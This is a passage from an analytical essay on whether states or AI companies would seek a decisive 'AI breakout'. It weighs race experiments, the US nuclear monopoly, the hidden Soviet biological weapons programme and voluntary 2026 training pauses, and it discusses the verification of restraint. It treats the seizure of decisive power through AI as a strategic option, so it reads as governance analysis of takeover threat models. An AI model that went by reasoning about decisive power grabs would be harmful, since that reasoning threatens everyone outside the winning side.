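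The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often on average than players who were ahead. But once a simple model accounts for both players' previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more complicated model, players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only after both players had just chosen Safe, and this result was statistically significant only when the model also included each player's first move. The idea is plausible but needs a new experiment designed to test it.

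Every player faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more cautious people would have been without one. A real loss of control could harm everyone, but the setback in the experiment harmed only the winner, so fear of a shared catastrophe did not affect players' choices.

### What volunteers can't tell us about governments

The students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment earned about $30 each, and the online players in the AI race could win at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. Payments this small don't show whether much larger stakes, such as losing a country or starting a war, would make leaders more careful or make the fear of being second overwhelming.

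Students and online volunteers also differ from heads of government, who have usually competed for power for most of their lives. A president has advisers, intelligence reports and a bureaucracy, which might restrain a reckless decision or might all repeat the same mistaken estimate of a rival's actions. The volunteers mostly played anonymously against strangers, with no way to negotiate with them or inspect what they were doing.

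The most important difference between the experiments and a real crisis may be that experimenters tell players the rules. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, everyone knew that the winner would take everything and that each side had an even chance. No government will know the stakes and odds of an AI breakout in this way. The experiments can show how people act once they believe a prize is decisive, but not whether leaders would believe it.

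The comparisons between versions of a game are therefore more useful than the percentages. They suggest that a long future is more dangerous when victory is permanent, and that fear can cause attacks that greed alone would not. The percentages don't show that two-thirds of governments would attempt a decisive breakout.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. If a large military lead always made a state seek permanent dominance, we would expect the United States to have tried during those years.

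Early in the nuclear age, some influential people favoured preventive attack or the threat of war. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, also favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make the Soviet government accept international control of atomic energy.

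The American government first tried to negotiate international control of nuclear technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, such as uranium mines and enrichment plants, and spread the plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and similar plants of their own, so they could respond before it had a usable arsenal. This was an early version of the case for enforcing restraint through inspection and a timely restart.

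Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and settle the details of inspection later.

Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December, and the plan went no further. Stalin had already made the bomb a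 national priority in August 1945.

### Whether the United States was unable or unwilling

The American atomic arsenal was much weaker than its reputation. It contained nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in pieces, and it took 39 people more than two days to assemble one. Until 1948, only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

Even a much larger attack might not have won a war. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. But it did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent its army from advancing into Western Europe.

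So the Soviet Union could retaliate without nuclear weapons. In terms of the running example, an American attack would probably not have brought dominance, and failure would have meant another world war rather than a race. If failure is worth −20, even a very patient state should attack only if its chance of success is above 77%. On these figures, a government that cared only about power would also have held back.

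American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A government that thinks it has four more years has little reason to start a war now, and it may learn that it was wrong only after the opportunity has passed.

There is also evidence that American leaders were unwilling to strike first. NSC-68, the government's major review of strategy in 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because it would be repugnant to many Americans and partly because it doubted that atomic bombing would make the Soviet Union give in. Later that year, President Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. His administration disowned the Navy Secretary's call for such a war, and the Air Force suspended a general who had talked about launching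 one.

If the United States had held back only because it was weak, preventive war should have become more attractive as its arsenal grew. By 1953, it had more than a thousand warheads. President Eisenhower wondered privately whether his duty to future generations might require him to start a war at the best moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. He also asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined Soviet Union after a victory, which suggests he placed a low value on winning.

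The United States' inability to strike decisively seems enough to explain why it did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1948. Moral and political reluctance probably mattered more afterwards, when a first strike looked more feasible and officials still refused to plan for one as policy. But the Soviet Union had its own bombs by then, which made an attack more dangerous. The United States never had both an arsenal it considered decisive and a rival that could do it little harm, so nobody can cleanly separate inability from reluctance as explanations for its restraint.

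The United States did try to prolong its nuclear monopoly through secrecy and control of materials, though its leaders were not willing to go to war for it. A 1946 law ended most nuclear cooperation even with Britain, America's wartime partner, and the two governments tried to buy up the world's known supplies of uranium.

This history is good evidence against the idea that any state with a large lead will automatically try to make it permanent. It is weaker evidence about what a government would do if it believed an AI breakout would be quick, easy and decisive. Preventive war meant killing millions of people in full view of the world. Someone ordering an AI breakout might expect to disable rivals without killing anyone, or might tell themselves that they were only building a better model. They might then feel much less of the moral reluctance that restrained Truman and Eisenhower.

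### A secret programme without a decisive prize

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state may cheat even if it can't hope to become dominant. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

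The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it.

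The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union stood to gain far less from biological weapons than from a decisive strategic advantage, because they could not have freed it from the threat of American nuclear retaliation. The United States had abandoned its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because it thought the weapons had little military value. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were still working on biological weapons in secret, so fear as well as ambition may have motivated the Soviet programme.

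Slow detection is enough to explain why retaliation didn't deter the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, 14 years before Pasechnik defected. In the running example, a seven-year delay in detection was already too long for retaliation to deter a state that weights each year at 0.9 of the year before.

When the evidence arrived, the American and British governments responded mildly. They pressed Soviet leaders mostly in private, because they didn't want to endanger Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms or other arms agreements. They also didn't want to resume a biological arms race. A threat to answer cheating by building the same weapon works only if the state making the threat wants that weapon. This is less of a problem for AI, since most governments would want to restart a programme they had paused, unless they thought that racing was more dangerous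 than losing.

This violation shows that an AI agreement could fail even if no state believed it could dominate the world. A state might secretly continue its research because the work was useful, its rival seemed untrustworthy and nobody was likely to find out. But one notorious violation doesn't show how often states cheat, and the lack of inspection made cheating easier in this case.

### Pauses by AI companies in 2026

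AI companies have sometimes voluntarily paused work for short periods. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and imposed a 14-day wait on itself, which shows that a leading company will accept some delay without waiting for a binding agreement. The delay is a real sacrifice if AI progress is accelerating. METR measured progress at Anthropic at about twice the old pace, and at that rate six weeks of progress equals about three months at the old pace.

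But a company that delays one training run can continue its other research, keep selling its existing models and end the delay whenever it likes. The delay may also give it time to fix a security problem or earn it more trust from customers and regulators. It does not have to give up permanent dominance. A company is also subject to a government that could seize its models or shut it down, so its restraint is weak evidence about how a state would behave.

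A harder test would be whether a developer that believed it could gain a decisive lead by continuing would still stop for a year or more while its rivals kept working. Outside evaluators would need to confirm that it had stopped, including its work on internal models.
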